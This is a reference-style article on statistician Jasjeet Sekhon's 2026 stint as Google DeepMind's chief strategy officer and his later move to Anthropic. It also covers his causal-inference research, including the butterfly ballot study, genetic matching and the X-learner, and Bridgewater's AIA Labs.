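# Jasjeet Sekhon's appointment as chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind

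## The appointment in March 2026

Jasjeet Sekhon, a statistician, was chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence (AI) unit, for about eight months in 2026. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and then its chief executive, announced the appointment on 18 March. Sekhon came from Bridgewater Associates, an American investment firm, where he had been chief scientist and head of AI. On 16 November he wrote on X that he had left DeepMind and joined Anthropic, a competing AI company, according to *谷歌DeepMind首席战略官加入Anthropic* (2026), a brief report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (界面新闻).

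### The two companies

Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010. According to Business Insider's *Lila Ibrahim helps run Google's AI 'engine room'* (2024), Google bought it in 2014 and in 2023 combined it with the group inside Google that had invented the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. That group was Google Brain, and Hassabis took charge of the merged unit, as ITPro's *Demis Hassabis* reported at the time.

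The unit's best-known product is Gemini, a family of large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text to predict language and so produce it. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are the usual examples of frontier labs, the industry's term for the few companies that train the most capable general models. DeepMind's stated aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Companies define AGI differently, so two executives can both claim to be close to it and mean different things.

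Bridgewater runs hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds for large investors that can bet on prices falling as well as rising. Ray Dalio founded the firm and gave up control in 2022. Fortune (2023) called it the world's largest hedge fund. It managed about $92 billion at the end of September 2025, and its flagship fund, Pure Alpha, returned 34% in 2025, according to Reuters reporter Anirban Sen. That year was the most profitable in the firm's five decades.

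The fund takes its name from alpha, a term Sekhon also used when he announced his move. Alpha is the part of an investment return that does not come from movements in the overall market. If the share market gains 10% and a fund with ordinary exposure to shares gains 13%, the extra three percentage points are alpha. Investors pay high fees for it because they can buy the market's return cheaply elsewhere. Sekhon worked on finding alpha at AIA Labs, Bridgewater's AI research and investment unit, which he co-founded in 2023.

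### The announcement

Hassabis announced the appointment in a LinkedIn post on Wednesday 18 March. Reuters published *Exclusive-Bridgewater’s chief scientist Sekhon to join Google’s DeepMind AI unit* (Sen, 2026) the same day, with a time stamp of 5:55 PM. Although the story is labelled "exclusive", Sen attributes the news to Hassabis's post, so either the post came first or Reuters revised the story after the post went up. Sekhon shared the post and added his own statement on Thursday 19 March, according to CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*.

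Chowdhry reprinted Hassabis's message at length in *Google DeepMind*. Most of the message is about AGI, with little about Sekhon. Hassabis recalled that the founders started DeepMind because they expected AGI to become the most transformative technology anyone had invented. He said it would help in science, medicine and productivity, but called the "challenges and complexities" enormous. He wrote that bringing AGI safely into the world would take thoughtfulness and foresight, and presented the hire as part of DeepMind's contribution to that effort. He called Sekhon "uniquely experienced" but cited only his job at Bridgewater, and did not mention his academic career, which included professorships at Harvard, Berkeley and Yale.

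In a similar statement, Sekhon called AGI a technology "without precedent" and committed himself to guiding it responsibly for everyone's benefit. He chose DeepMind over its rivals because he believed it was "the frontier lab best positioned to develop AGI safely to empower humans". The passages CRN quotes don't explain why he believed this. Eight months later, he was working for one of those rivals.

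He also explained why he had gone into finance. Markets, he wrote, are "the ultimate game", because nobody can solve them and their benchmarks never saturate. A benchmark saturates when AI models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates a good model from a better one. Markets stay difficult because other traders adapt to whatever works. That explains building AI at a hedge fund, but the only reasons he gave for leaving one were the importance of AGI and his opinion of DeepMind. He had been following Google's models before he joined. Bridgewater's *Jasjeet Sekhon*, his profile page from before the move, lists a November 2025 piece in which he and Greg Jensen, the firm's co-chief investment officer, discussed what Gemini 3 meant for economies and markets.

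Press reports gave a more commercial motive for the hire. Sen linked it to Google's effort to close the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic, and CRN wrote that DeepMind wanted "a leg up on the competition". Neither Sekhon nor Hassabis described it that way, though Sekhon's phrase "best positioned" is a comparison with rivals, and Hassabis wrote that he wanted to accelerate the work. Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, and the strategy chief of its main AI unit would probably have views on how some of that money was spent.

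### What the job was

Hassabis said Sekhon would "partner with me on strategy cutting across research, commercialisation, policy and more". The Indian magazine Business Today described a broader role, writing that he would be "responsible for the company's research efforts, commercialisation, policy and more". Halder's *Google DeepMind Appoints Jasjeet Sekhon as Chief Strategy Officer* used nearly the same words, so the two reports are probably not separate evidence.

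Hassabis and Business Today both listed research, commerce and policy, but Hassabis said Sekhon would work on strategy that touches those areas, while Business Today described the areas themselves as his job.

Bridgewater gave a third description in a profile dated 15 June 2026, when he had been in the job for about three months. It wrote that he "leads cross-cutting initiatives spanning technical research, commercialization, and policy". Leading initiatives is more than advising a chief executive but much less than heading departments. Sekhon was by then a Bridgewater director, and directors usually supply or approve their own biographies, so he probably agreed to the wording. That one sentence is the closest thing to a public account of the work in his own words.

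These differences matter because a strategy officer and a head of research hold different kinds of authority. A head of research decides which models the teams train, how they divide computing power and whom they hire, and answers for the results. A product head decides what ships and when. A strategy officer normally commands none of these teams, but works on decisions that span departments, such as how much computing power to give research and how much to give paying customers. The officer gathers evidence and helps the teams' leaders agree. The officer's success depends heavily on whether the chief executive listens.

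DeepMind was recruiting for this type of work, at a lower rank, in the week of the announcement. Its advertisement, *Strategy and Special Projects, Office of the CEO*, was for a post in London and had a closing date of 20 March 2026. The company wanted someone to prepare business cases, win senior executives' agreement and then "lead and influence teams" to carry out the plan. The successful candidate would have no department and would instead need "significant influence and credibility".

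Other people already ran the areas in question, which is the strongest evidence against Business Today's version. Koray Kavukcuoglu was DeepMind's chief technology officer and Google's chief AI architect. In August 2026 Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, put him in charge of Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app, according to memos published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis added that Gemini was in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while", which suggests that the arrangement predated the announcement.

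Lila Ibrahim was in charge of policy. As chief operating officer, she oversaw government relations, external affairs, legal matters and the ethics and responsibility work, according to Milken Institute's *Lila Ibrahim*. Royle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana* that she became chief AI readiness officer earlier in 2026. Her new role included overseeing the company's global affairs and responsibility teams, according to Stackforce's *Lila Ibrahim*, a copy of her professional profile. The evidence on the commercial side is older. MIT Technology Review's *Colin Murdoch*, a speaker biography from 2024, lists Murdoch as chief business officer, but he may have left that post by March 2026. Sekhon did not replace the people in charge of research and policy, though, and Hassabis's more modest wording fits the facts better.

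It is less clear whether DeepMind had a chief strategy officer before him. Sen, CRN and Chowdhry name no predecessor, but Hassabis did not call the post new. That omission is weak evidence either way, though Hassabis (2018), in *Our first COO Lila Ibrahim takes DeepMind to the next level*, did introduce Ibrahim as the company's "first ever Chief Operating Officer".

In the 2018 post, Hassabis also wrote that Ibrahim would partner with him, but "to design, build and manage" the company's growth. Those verbs describe an operating executive's work, and he used none of them for Sekhon.

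DeepMind already had teams working on strategy. An undated Google DeepMind advertisement, *Principal, Strategy & Operations*, is for a manager in a team that works as an in-house consultancy, taking on "knotty strategic questions" for the leadership. That manager would report to a Director of Strategy and Operations. Google DeepMind has also advertised for a director in a separate Technology Strategy function, which advises on computing power and infrastructure investment across Google. Sekhon's title ranked above all of these posts. It is not clear from the announcements whether the teams came under him or carried on reporting as before while he worked alongside Hassabis.

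### The seat on Bridgewater's board

In the first days of coverage, Business Today wrote that Sekhon was not leaving Bridgewater entirely and would "remain" part of its board of directors, which wrongly implied that he already had a seat. Hassabis wrote that Sekhon "now joins the board", a line that Business Today quotes in its next sentence. Sen reported that Sekhon would join the board after leaving his existing roles, as did the trade publication Hedgeweek.

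Bridgewater's earlier profile of Sekhon recorded that he joined in 2018 as head of machine learning and rose to chief scientist and head of AI, with no mention of a directorship. Its June 2026 profile describes those jobs as past and lists him as a board member. He therefore took on a new role at the firm when he gave up his operating work, which matters more to the question of conflicting interests than keeping an existing board seat would have.

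The board that Sekhon joined is presumably the one that oversees Bridgewater's operating company, though Hassabis and the press wrote only of "the board". Bridgewater's *Our Operating Board of Directors* says that this board looks after the company's mission and long-term strategy, chooses and evaluates the chief executive, plans for succession and approves budgets. Its members are equity owners, senior employees, the chief executive and outside directors. None of these duties involves running the company day to day or picking investments, and Sen noted that Sekhon had no investing responsibilities at Bridgewater even as an executive.

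### What the companies left out

Hassabis's post did not give Sekhon's salary, team, start date or reporting line, and neither did press reports. The only public salary figure for a DeepMind strategy job comes from an advertisement for a principal, with base pay of $159,000 to $252,000 in the United States. That job is at least two levels below chief strategy officer, so the figure does not indicate what Sekhon earned. Because his start date is unknown, the usual figure of eight months is counted from the announcement of his hiring to the announcement of his departure, and he may have worked there for less time.

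The phrase "partner with me" and CRN's statement that Sekhon would work directly with Hassabis suggest that he reported to Hassabis, then the chief executive. This applies only until 5 August, when Hassabis gave up the daily running of DeepMind to become its chair and Kavukcuoglu took over, reporting to Pichai. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned Sekhon or his post in the memos they released that day. Sekhon might have followed Hassabis into the work on long-term AGI questions or come under Kavukcuoglu with the other executives, but neither company has said which.

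## Sekhon's academic work on cause and effect

Sekhon taught political science and statistics for almost twenty years before he joined Bridgewater. Much of his research dealt with how to tell what an action changed when nobody can see what would have happened without it. He developed his methods by studying ballots, job-training schemes and campaign letters, and AIA Labs later applied causal reasoning to markets.

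### From Cornell to Yale

The dates here come from Sekhon's own *Curriculum Vitae* (Sekhon, 2023). He received his first degree from the University of British Columbia in 1993 and his doctorate from Cornell's Department of Government in 1999. Harvard appointed him assistant professor in January 1999 and associate professor five years later. He moved to the University of California, Berkeley, in July 2005, added a post in its statistics department in 2011, and held a named chair there from 2014 to June 2021. Yale made him Eugene Meyer Professor in July 2020, while he still held the Berkeley chair.

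Sekhon was teaching at Berkeley when Bridgewater hired him, though accounts disagree about this. Bridgewater dates his arrival to 2018 and his CV first lists the firm in 2019, but in both years he had long since left Harvard and had not yet started at Yale. He continued to publish after he joined, with articles in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2021 and *Econometrica* in 2023.

### The outcome nobody sees

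Causal inference is the branch of statistics that estimates what an action changed, as distinct from what merely occurred with it. Sekhon's papers use a framework that statisticians name after Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin. It gives every person *i* two potential outcomes: one with the treatment, Y(1), and one without it, Y(0). "Treatment" can mean a drug, a training course or a letter. The effect on that person is the difference:

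$$D_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$$

Only one of the two outcomes happens. Researchers can observe a man's wage after he takes a training course, but not the wage he would have earned without it, so they compare groups. If a coin toss decides who takes the course, the two groups will be alike on average, and the difference between their average wages estimates the course's average effect.

Without the coin toss, the people who sign up may differ from those who don't. They may be more ambitious, and ambition may have raised their wages anyway. Statisticians call ambition a confounder here because it influences both the treatment and the outcome. Sekhon's best-known papers either look for a fair substitute for the missing outcome or test one that other researchers trusted.

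### The butterfly ballot

In the 2000 US presidential election, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. Heavily Democratic Palm Beach County used an unusual ballot that listed candidates in two facing columns, like a butterfly's wings, with one line of punch holes down the middle. Bush was listed first on the left and had the first hole. Al Gore was listed second on the left, but the second hole was for Pat Buchanan of the small Reform Party, who was listed first on the right. A Gore supporter who read only the left column could easily punch the wrong hole, and thousands of voters complained that the ballot had confused them.

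*The Butterfly Did It* (Wand, Shotts and colleagues, 2001) examined whether the ballot had caused Buchanan's 3,411 votes in the county. Sekhon, then an assistant professor at Harvard, was one of six authors, all of whom had served as unpaid expert witnesses in one of the lawsuits over the ballot.

They first tested whether the vote was unusual. They predicted Buchanan's share in 3,053 American counties from the 1996 results and census data, using estimators that give no weight to extreme cases. In an ordinary regression, a county like Palm Beach would have pulled the prediction towards its own result, making that result look less unusual. In their main model, Palm Beach's result was further from its prediction than any other county's. The model predicted 438 votes for Buchanan there, 2,973 fewer than he received.

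An unusual result can have other causes, though. The second-largest outlier was Jasper County in South Carolina, where trouble with a voting machine in one precinct had produced 239 votes for Buchanan and one each for Bush and Gore. To show that the ballot caused the Palm Beach result, the researchers needed data on voters from the same county who had not used it.

Absentee voters were a suitable comparison group because the county used the butterfly layout only on election day. Buchanan won 0.85% of the election-day vote and 0.22% of the absentee vote. At the absentee rate, he would have received about 854 of the 387,356 election-day votes, but he received 3,310. The difference, 2,456, is one estimate of the number of votes cast for him by mistake.

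However, people choose to vote absentee, and some of them are soldiers stationed overseas. If such voters like Buchanan less, the same gap would appear even with a clear ballot. Wand and colleagues acknowledged this and calculated the gap for all 67 Florida counties, since the other counties also had absentee voters but no butterfly ballot. Allowing for the number of votes in each county, the Palm Beach gap was 6.3 standard deviations above zero, and the next largest was 1.65. Four counties had bigger raw gaps, but none of them cast more than 5,174 ballots, so a few dozen votes could change their percentages substantially.

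To show that the votes came from Gore, the authors used records of individual ballots, which also showed each voter's choice for the US Senate. Among people who voted for the Democratic Senate candidate, Bill Nelson, about 10.2 in every 1,000 chose Buchanan on the butterfly ballot, compared with 1.7 on the absentee ballot. Across Nelson's 269,835 election-day voters, that difference comes to about 2,300 mistakes. Nearly 90% of the absentee Nelson voters had chosen Gore, so the authors concluded that at least 2,000 of those votes were meant for him.

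They also addressed the possibility that Reform Party supporters in Palm Beach happened to live among Democrats. Buchanan received more votes in precincts that leaned Democratic than in others, but Reform candidates for other offices, whose names were not on the butterfly ballot, received fewer.

The three estimates of the number of mistakes (2,973, 2,456 and about 2,300) differ because each uses a different proxy for how Palm Beach voters would have voted on an ordinary ballot. All three are more than four times Bush's margin, which is the best reason to accept the paper's conclusion that, other things equal, Gore would have won the certified count in Florida. No recount could have shown this, because a clean hole beside Buchanan's name counts as a vote for Buchanan whatever the voter intended. The finding also had no legal effect, because the Florida Supreme Court had already ruled that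 the ballot was lawful.

### Genetic matching

Absentee voters in Florida were a ready-made comparison group, but researchers usually have to build one. A common method is matching, in which researchers pair each treated person with an untreated person who has similar characteristics and compare their outcomes. This is easy with one characteristic, but with eight, someone has to decide whether a gap of five years in age matters more than a gap of one year in schooling.

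Many researchers get round this by matching people with similar propensity scores. A propensity score is the probability that a person with given characteristics receives the treatment. The method works if the model behind the score is right, so the usual advice is to check whether the matched groups look alike and to revise the model if they don't. In *Genetic Matching for Estimating Causal Effects*, Diamond and Sekhon (2012) reviewed 23 articles that applied matching in a leading economics journal between 2000 and August 2010. Only eleven gave any measure of how alike the groups were, and only one gave it for every variable.

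Diamond and Sekhon handed the checking to a computer. Their method measures how far apart two people are with this formula:

$$\mathrm{GMD}(X_i, X_j; W) = \sqrt{(X_i - X_j)^{T}\,(S^{-1/2})^{T}\,W\,S^{-1/2}\,(X_i - X_j)}$$

X is a person's list of characteristics. S is the covariance matrix, which measures how much each characteristic varies in the sample and how they vary together, and it puts years and dollars on a common scale. W holds one weight for each characteristic. If all the weights equal one, the formula becomes the Mahalanobis distance, a standard measure in statistics. If the propensity score is one of the characteristics and has nearly all the weight, the method becomes propensity score matching.

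The weights can change which person is matched to a trainee. In an invented example, a 25-year-old trainee earned $2,000 in the year before his course. One possible match is 35 and earned $2,000, and another is 25 and earned $9,500. The standard deviation is ten years for age and $5,000 for earnings, and the two are unrelated. With both weights at 1, the 35-year-old is the match, because he is 1 unit away from the trainee and the higher earner is 1.5 units away. Raising the weight on age to 4 doubles the 35-year-old's distance to 2 and leaves the other man's at 1.5, so the higher earner becomes the match and the estimated effect of the course changes.

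The program searches for good weights in these steps:

1. It proposes a batch of weight sets, for example 1,000 of them.
2. For each set, it matches the whole sample and tests whether the two groups look alike on every characteristic, both in their averages and in their full distributions.
3. It scores each set by its worst test, meaning the one with the lowest p-value. A low p-value marks a difference that chance would rarely produce between groups that were really alike.
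4. It builds the next batch from the sets that scored best, and repeats.

The method is called genetic because of this evolutionary search and has nothing to do with DNA, as Greifer points out in *Genetic Matching, from the Ground Up*. Sekhon had developed the search algorithm in the 1990s with Walter Mebane, who also co-wrote the butterfly ballot paper. The search excludes outcome data, so a researcher can't use it to look for a preferred answer.

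Diamond and Sekhon tested the method on a case where the right answer was known. In the mid-1970s an American programme, the National Supported Work Demonstration, gave disadvantaged people 6 to 18 months of work experience and picked the participants at random. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde replaced the programme's randomly chosen control group with people from two national surveys, to see which statistical methods could still recover the experimental result. Other researchers later used different subsets of his sample, and Diamond and Sekhon tried three versions. The table gives the estimated effect of the programme on 1978 earnings.

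| Sample of participants | Experiment | Matched to Current Population Survey | Matched to Panel Study of Income Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehejia and Wahba's | $1,794 | $1,734 | $1,045 |
| Smith and Todd's | $2,748 | $1,631 | $1,331 |
| LaLonde's | $886 | $281 | −$571 |

The first matched estimate is $60 from the experimental figure, and the other five miss by $605 to $1,457. But the first estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −$298 to $3,766, which includes zero. It also comes from a disputed sample. Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba had kept people who entered the experiment late only if they had been out of work beforehand, and Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd objected. In Smith and Todd's own sample, which excluded the late entrants, genetic matching produced groups that looked even more alike, but its estimate was $1,117 too low.

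Groups with similar recorded characteristics can still differ in ways that nobody recorded. The programme had recruited former addicts and former prisoners, for instance, but the survey data had no variable for either. LaLonde's version also lacked a second year of past earnings. Matching always assumes that the recorded characteristics capture everything that matters, and Diamond and Sekhon warned that such assumptions "cannot be tested by simulations or proven mathematically".

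The method has a clear advantage when the assumption holds. In one simulation, the authors set the true effect at $1,000 and made every relevant characteristic available. Genetic matching was off by about 4%, while matching on a badly specified propensity score was off by 51%, slightly worse than making no adjustment (49%). The authors designed that test, but genetic matching also had the smallest typical error in all seven scenarios of a simulation created by other researchers.

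The method won a political science prize in 2005, years before the final article came out. Sekhon released it as free software for the statistical language R. The package's listing, *Multivariate and Propensity Score Matching with Balance Optimization* (Sekhon, 2024), still named him as maintainer in October 2024.

### The dispute over close elections

Some research designs are meant to deal with unrecorded differences as well. One is regression discontinuity, which applies where a cut-off determines who gets a treatment. If a scholarship goes to everyone with 70 marks or more, pupils with 70 and pupils with 69 should be similar in ability, ambition and everything else, so the scholarship probably caused any later gap between them.

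Elections also have a cut-off, which the economist David Lee used in 2008 to measure how much a party gains in US House races from already holding the seat. He compared the next election's results in districts the Democrats had barely won with those in districts they had barely lost. The comparison is fair if very close races are decided more or less by luck. More than twenty studies of elections in various countries used the same design.

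Caughey and Sekhon (2011), in *Elections and the Regression Discontinuity Design*, tested whether luck decides very close elections. They assembled corrected data on House races from 1942 to 2008 and counted how often the party that already held the seat won the closest ones.

| Margin of victory | Races | Won by the party holding the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 320 | 181 (57%) |
| Under 1 point | 167 | 107 (64%) |
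| Under 0.5 points | 85 | 59 (69%) |
| Under 0.25 points | 45 | 29 (64%) |

The share rises as the margin shrinks, apart from a dip in the smallest group, whereas it should approach 50% if luck decided these races. There was other evidence against luck. *Congressional Quarterly*, which rated the races each October, had a favourite in 44 of the very close ones, and 31 of those favourites won. Candidates with much more political experience than their opponents won 70% of the time. Sekhon wrote that "close House elections are anything but random" in a message that the statistician Andrew Gelman posted in *Regression discontinuity designs* (2011).

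Earlier researchers had missed the pattern for two reasons. Lee fitted a smooth curve through all the races, including landslides, which barely responds to results in the last half-point. Justin McCrary had tested whether Democrats won more than their share of close races. They didn't, because each party had an advantage in its own seats and these advantages cancelled out.

If parties that barely hold a seat tend to have stronger candidates, they will do well in the next election partly for that reason, but Lee's estimate will include the whole gain as an effect of holding the seat. Caughey and Sekhon thought the true advantage might be a fraction of the estimate, or even zero. They could not say how parties managed to win so many close races, but they suspected well-organised campaigns. Recounts did not explain the pattern, because the first reported winner almost never lost in a later count.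 They still preferred the design to ordinary regression because researchers can check its assumption.

Eggers, Folke and colleagues (2013), in *On The Validity Of The Regression Discontinuity Design For Estimating Electoral Effects*, replied with data on more than 40,000 close races. They looked for the same pattern in 20 electoral settings across ten countries, including House elections in other periods, and found no other case. They also doubted that campaigns could produce the pattern, which seemed to require a candidate to know that the race was within a fraction of a point and then find just enough extra votes, while an opponent with the same incentive failed to. They concluded that the House result might be due to chance.

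Eggers and colleagues also showed that the many differences between narrow winners and losers stemmed from which party had held the seat. Once they accounted for this, the gaps in money, experience and expert ratings were no longer statistically significant. Erikson and Rader (2017) reached the same conclusion in *Much Ado About Nothing* by comparing the holding party's narrow winners with its narrow losers. They found that the winners had no measurable advantage in spending, experience or anything else in the data.

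Chance is a plausible explanation, though not an overwhelming one. Erikson and Rader give a p-value of 0.004 for the jump at the threshold. Across 20 independent settings with no real effect, at least one result that extreme would appear about 8% of the time. Their comparison of winners with losers also rests on small groups (in Democratic-held seats, 25 wins and 8 losses), so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The pattern's absence everywhere else is stronger evidence, since some of those places had weaker safeguards against manipulation than the modern House.

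The estimate held up better than Caughey and Sekhon had feared. Erikson and Rader put the advantage of holding a seat at 7.6 points. Their figure was 7.9 when they dropped the closest races and 7.3 when they used only those. Caughey and Sekhon's lasting contribution is probably their check of the luck assumption. Eggers and colleagues disputed their reading of the House data but agreed that researchers must justify the assumption for each new set of elections.

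### The X-learner

All of these studies estimate one average effect, but a treatment can help some people and do nothing for others. A campaign that can afford only 10,000 letters wants to know who will respond to them. It needs the average effect among people with particular characteristics *x*, which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect:

$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

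Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) proposed the X-learner in *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*. It estimates how a treatment's effect varies from person to person. The X-learner is a meta-learner, which means it splits the problem into ordinary prediction tasks that any machine-learning method can do. One such method is the random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

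Two simpler recipes already existed. The S-learner trains a single model on everyone, with the treatment as one more input, and predicts each person's outcome with the treatment switched on and then off. The T-learner trains two models, one on the treated people and one on the untreated, and subtracts one prediction from the other. The X-learner starts like the T-learner and adds two stages:

1. Train a model of outcomes on the untreated group, $\hat\mu_0$, and another on the treated group, $\hat\mu_1$.
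2. Use each model to fill in the missing outcomes of the other group. This gives every person an imputed effect:

$$\tilde D_i^1 = Y_i^1 - \hat\mu_0(X_i^1) \quad \text{(treated)}, \qquad \tilde D_i^0 = \hat\mu_1(X_i^0) - Y_i^0 \quad \text{(untreated)}$$

   Then train a model on the imputed effects in each group, which yields two estimates of the effect, $\hat\tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_0$.

3. Average the two estimates:

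$$\hat\tau(x) = (1 - g(x))\,\hat\tau_1(x) + g(x)\,\hat\tau_0(x)$$

The weight *g* lies between 0 and 1, and Sekhon and his co-authors usually set it to the estimated propensity score. If few people received the treatment, *g* is small and the result relies mainly on the treated people's imputed effects. Those effects are calculated using the model of the untreated group, which is fitted to plenty of data.

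In an invented example, three workers take a training course and 297 similar workers do not. Each of three age bands has one trainee and 99 others. The true effect of the course is to add about $2 an hour to the wage of any worker who takes it.

| Age band | Average wage, untrained | Trainee's wage | T-learner's estimate | X-learner's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | $10.00 | $11.80 | $3.33 | $2.01 |
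| 30 to 50 | $14.00 | $16.30 | −$0.67 | $1.97 |
| Over 50 | $10.00 | $11.90 | $3.33 | $2.01 |

With only three trainees, a careful analyst will just fit their average wage, $13.33. The data on the 297 others are enough to show that wages peak in middle age. The T-learner subtracts the wages predicted for the others from the trainees' flat average, and so estimates that the course harms the middle group. This estimate is wrong only because the two models don't match.

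The X-learner calculates differences in earnings before simplifying them. The trainees earn $1.80, $2.30 and $1.90 more than untrained people of their own age, an average gain of $2.00. The effects imputed for the untrained workers contain the same error as the T-learner's estimates, but those effects get a weight of only 0.01 because one worker in 100 took the course. The estimated effect for the youngest band is therefore 0.01 × $3.33 + 0.99 × $2.00, or about $2.01.

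The method therefore works best when one group is much larger than the other and the effect is simpler than the outcomes themselves. Untreated people often far outnumber treated people, because official records and online platforms make data on them easy to get. Künzel and colleagues proved a version of the advantage. If the effect follows a straight line and there are enough untreated people, the X-learner's mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of treated people. The T-learner has to learn both outcome curves. If these are continuous curves with bounded slopes in one variable, the best rate it can guarantee is $n^{-2/3}$. Cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 32 times as many treated people, compared with ten times as many for the X-learner. Künzel and colleagues offered only a conjecture for more general effects.

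They tried the method on data from a well-known Michigan experiment. Before the August 2006 primary, Alan Gerber and colleagues had sent 38,218 registered voters a letter that listed their own and their neighbours' voting records and promised an updated chart after the election. Another 191,243 people received nothing. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average, and the original researchers had found no evidence that the effect varied from person to person.

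Using the X-learner with random forests as its models, the authors found that the letter's effect did vary. The average effect was largest among people who had voted in three of the previous five elections, so a campaign with few letters should send them to that group. Among people who had voted only once, the letter seemed to make a small number less likely to vote. That fits reports of recipients who rang election officials to complain, but the authors recommended confirming any subgroups found this way on fresh data.

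This experiment is weak evidence that the X-learner beats its rivals, because with almost 230,000 people and only seven characteristics, all three methods gave similar answers. To see a difference, the authors had to simulate smaller samples, treating the T-learner's estimates as the truth and keeping the treated share at one in six. In these simulations, the X-learner had the smallest error and the T-learner the largest.

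The methods did disagree about a much smaller experiment, in which canvassers in Miami held ten-minute conversations with residents to reduce prejudice against transgender people. It had 501 participants and a clear average effect. The S-learner estimated an effect near zero for almost everyone, because its trees rarely split on the treatment, since other characteristics predicted attitudes better. The T-learner's estimates were the most spread out. The X-learner's estimates fell in between and showed the benefit concentrated in some participants. Nobody can check the estimate for any one person, because each person's outcome was observed only with the conversation or without it.

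Künzel and colleagues reported cases where other methods do better than the X-learner. If the treatment has no effect on most people, the S-learner usually beats it because the S-learner tends to ignore the treatment. If treated and untreated outcomes follow unrelated patterns, data from one group don't help predict outcomes in the other, and the T-learner does very well, although the X-learner often performed about as well in simulations. The X-learner's performance can also depend heavily on the machine-learning method used within it. Outside randomised experiments, the X-learner, like matching, assumes that there are no unrecorded confounders.

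The first stage is another weak point, because its errors carry over directly into the imputed effects. In the wage example, if the model had put untrained middle-aged workers at $13 instead of $14, that trainee's estimated gain would have been $3.30 instead of $2.30. *Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for General Responses* (2021) describes an alternative that is less sensitive to these errors, the R-learner of Xinkun Nie and Stefan Wager. It models the propensity score and the average outcome across both groups, and it can estimate effects accurately even when both models are somewhat inaccurate.

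## Bridgewater's AIA Labs and its fund

In the Michigan letter experiment, Sekhon and his co-authors had almost 230,000 voters and a random control group. An investor who wants to know how a rise in interest rates affects bond prices has no comparable sample or control group. There are only a few dozen sizeable economies, they influence one another, and nobody can rerun a year with a different central bank decision. Bridgewater described Sekhon's speciality as estimating causal relationships "in low signal-to-noise environments with limited data", which is a fair description of markets. The firm had already been interested in the problem for six years when it hired him in 2018.

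### How the unit came about

Greg Jensen joined Bridgewater in 1996 and is now one of its three chief investment officers. In 2012 he began thinking about how machine learning could help the firm invest, according to *Bridgewater starts $2 billion fund that uses machine learning for decision-making* (Basak, 2024). David Ferrucci joined the firm that year. He had led IBM's work on Watson, the computer that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and he stayed at Bridgewater until 2021 (Bridgewater, 2024).

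Sen (2025) dates the firm's move towards AI to Sekhon's arrival as Jensen's chief scientist, but Jensen told Institutional Investor (2026) that Bridgewater had been pursuing an "artificial investor" since 2012. The firm gave the work its own division, AIA Labs, in early 2023. Jensen explained to Basak that people who also had to run Pure Alpha, the flagship fund, "wouldn't be able to have the focus necessary".

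Sekhon and Bridgewater both say that he and Jensen founded the unit together. The firm also gives a good deal of credit to Nina Lozinski, who was 27 when Jensen asked her to help launch the unit. Under her leadership the team grew from six people to more than 50 scientists, engineers and investors, according to Bridgewater's *Aspen Institute Selects Nina Lozinski for Its 2026 Technology Leaders Initiative* (2026). Most of that growth is recent, since The Wealth Advisor counted 20 people before the fund opened to clients.

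At the end of 2025, Sen named Jensen and Sekhon as the team's leaders. Six months later, after Sekhon had gone to DeepMind, Sen named only Jensen. Lozinski is now co-head of AI and machine learning investment strategy. Oliver Simon, a partner who has worked on AIA since it began, heads the same function and leads the unit's investment strategy, according to Bridgewater's *Oliver Simon*. Presumably the two share the job. Both come from the investing side. Lozinski started in equities research, and Simon managed risk in interest rate options at Morgan Stanley before he joined.

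Neither of them has Sekhon's old title of chief scientist, and it is not clear who took over his scientific work. It may be Daniel Kang, who co-wrote all four technical papers that AIA Labs listed between June and August 2026, but that is a guess from the author lists.

### From expert system to artificial investor

An expert system is a computer program that applies rules written by human specialists. Bridgewater has invested this way for decades. A hypothetical rule might be to hold fewer of a government's bonds when it plans to borrow more than investors are likely to want to lend. People decide that borrowing matters, how to measure it and how strongly to react. The computer then applies the rule the same way to every country, every day. *AIA Labs*, the unit's own account of its work, describes the result as what Bridgewater believes is "the world's most valuable expert system".

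Such a system is limited to what people have thought of and had time to write down. Bridgewater argues that the information that moves markets keeps growing while human attention does not, so AIA Labs wants the computer to come up with the rules too. Jensen told Institutional Investor that computers would be "not just representing the insights but also generating the insights themselves". People at AIA train a machine that determines the rules, while in Bridgewater's other strategies people still write the rules with AI helping them do it faster. The stated aim is an artificial investor that can match or beat experts at every part of the job.

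The system combines models that learn from tabular data, such as tables of inflation rates and bond yields, with LLMs that read text and what Bridgewater calls "reasoning tools". Bridgewater describes the whole as a reasoning engine that can do fundamental research, but it has not published how work passes between the parts. It calls the tabular models "de-optimized" without defining the word. The term most likely means that the team deliberately stops them from fitting past data too closely.

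Jensen thought LLMs alone would not be enough. He told Basak in 2024 that they hallucinate and don't know "what the likely cause-and-effect relationships are". Models have improved a great deal since then, so his remark explains the original design better than it describes today's LLMs. The fund was due to use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity alongside Bridgewater's own. Jensen had personally invested in OpenAI and Anthropic years earlier.

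Basak reported two of the questions Bridgewater used to test the system. One was how asset prices would respond if Donald Trump won the 2024 election and raised tariffs on Chinese goods. The other was how the Federal Reserve's quantitative tightening, the shrinking of its bond holdings, would affect bond prices. Both are causal questions of the kind Sekhon studied as an academic, but they are harder than most of his because each involves only a single case.

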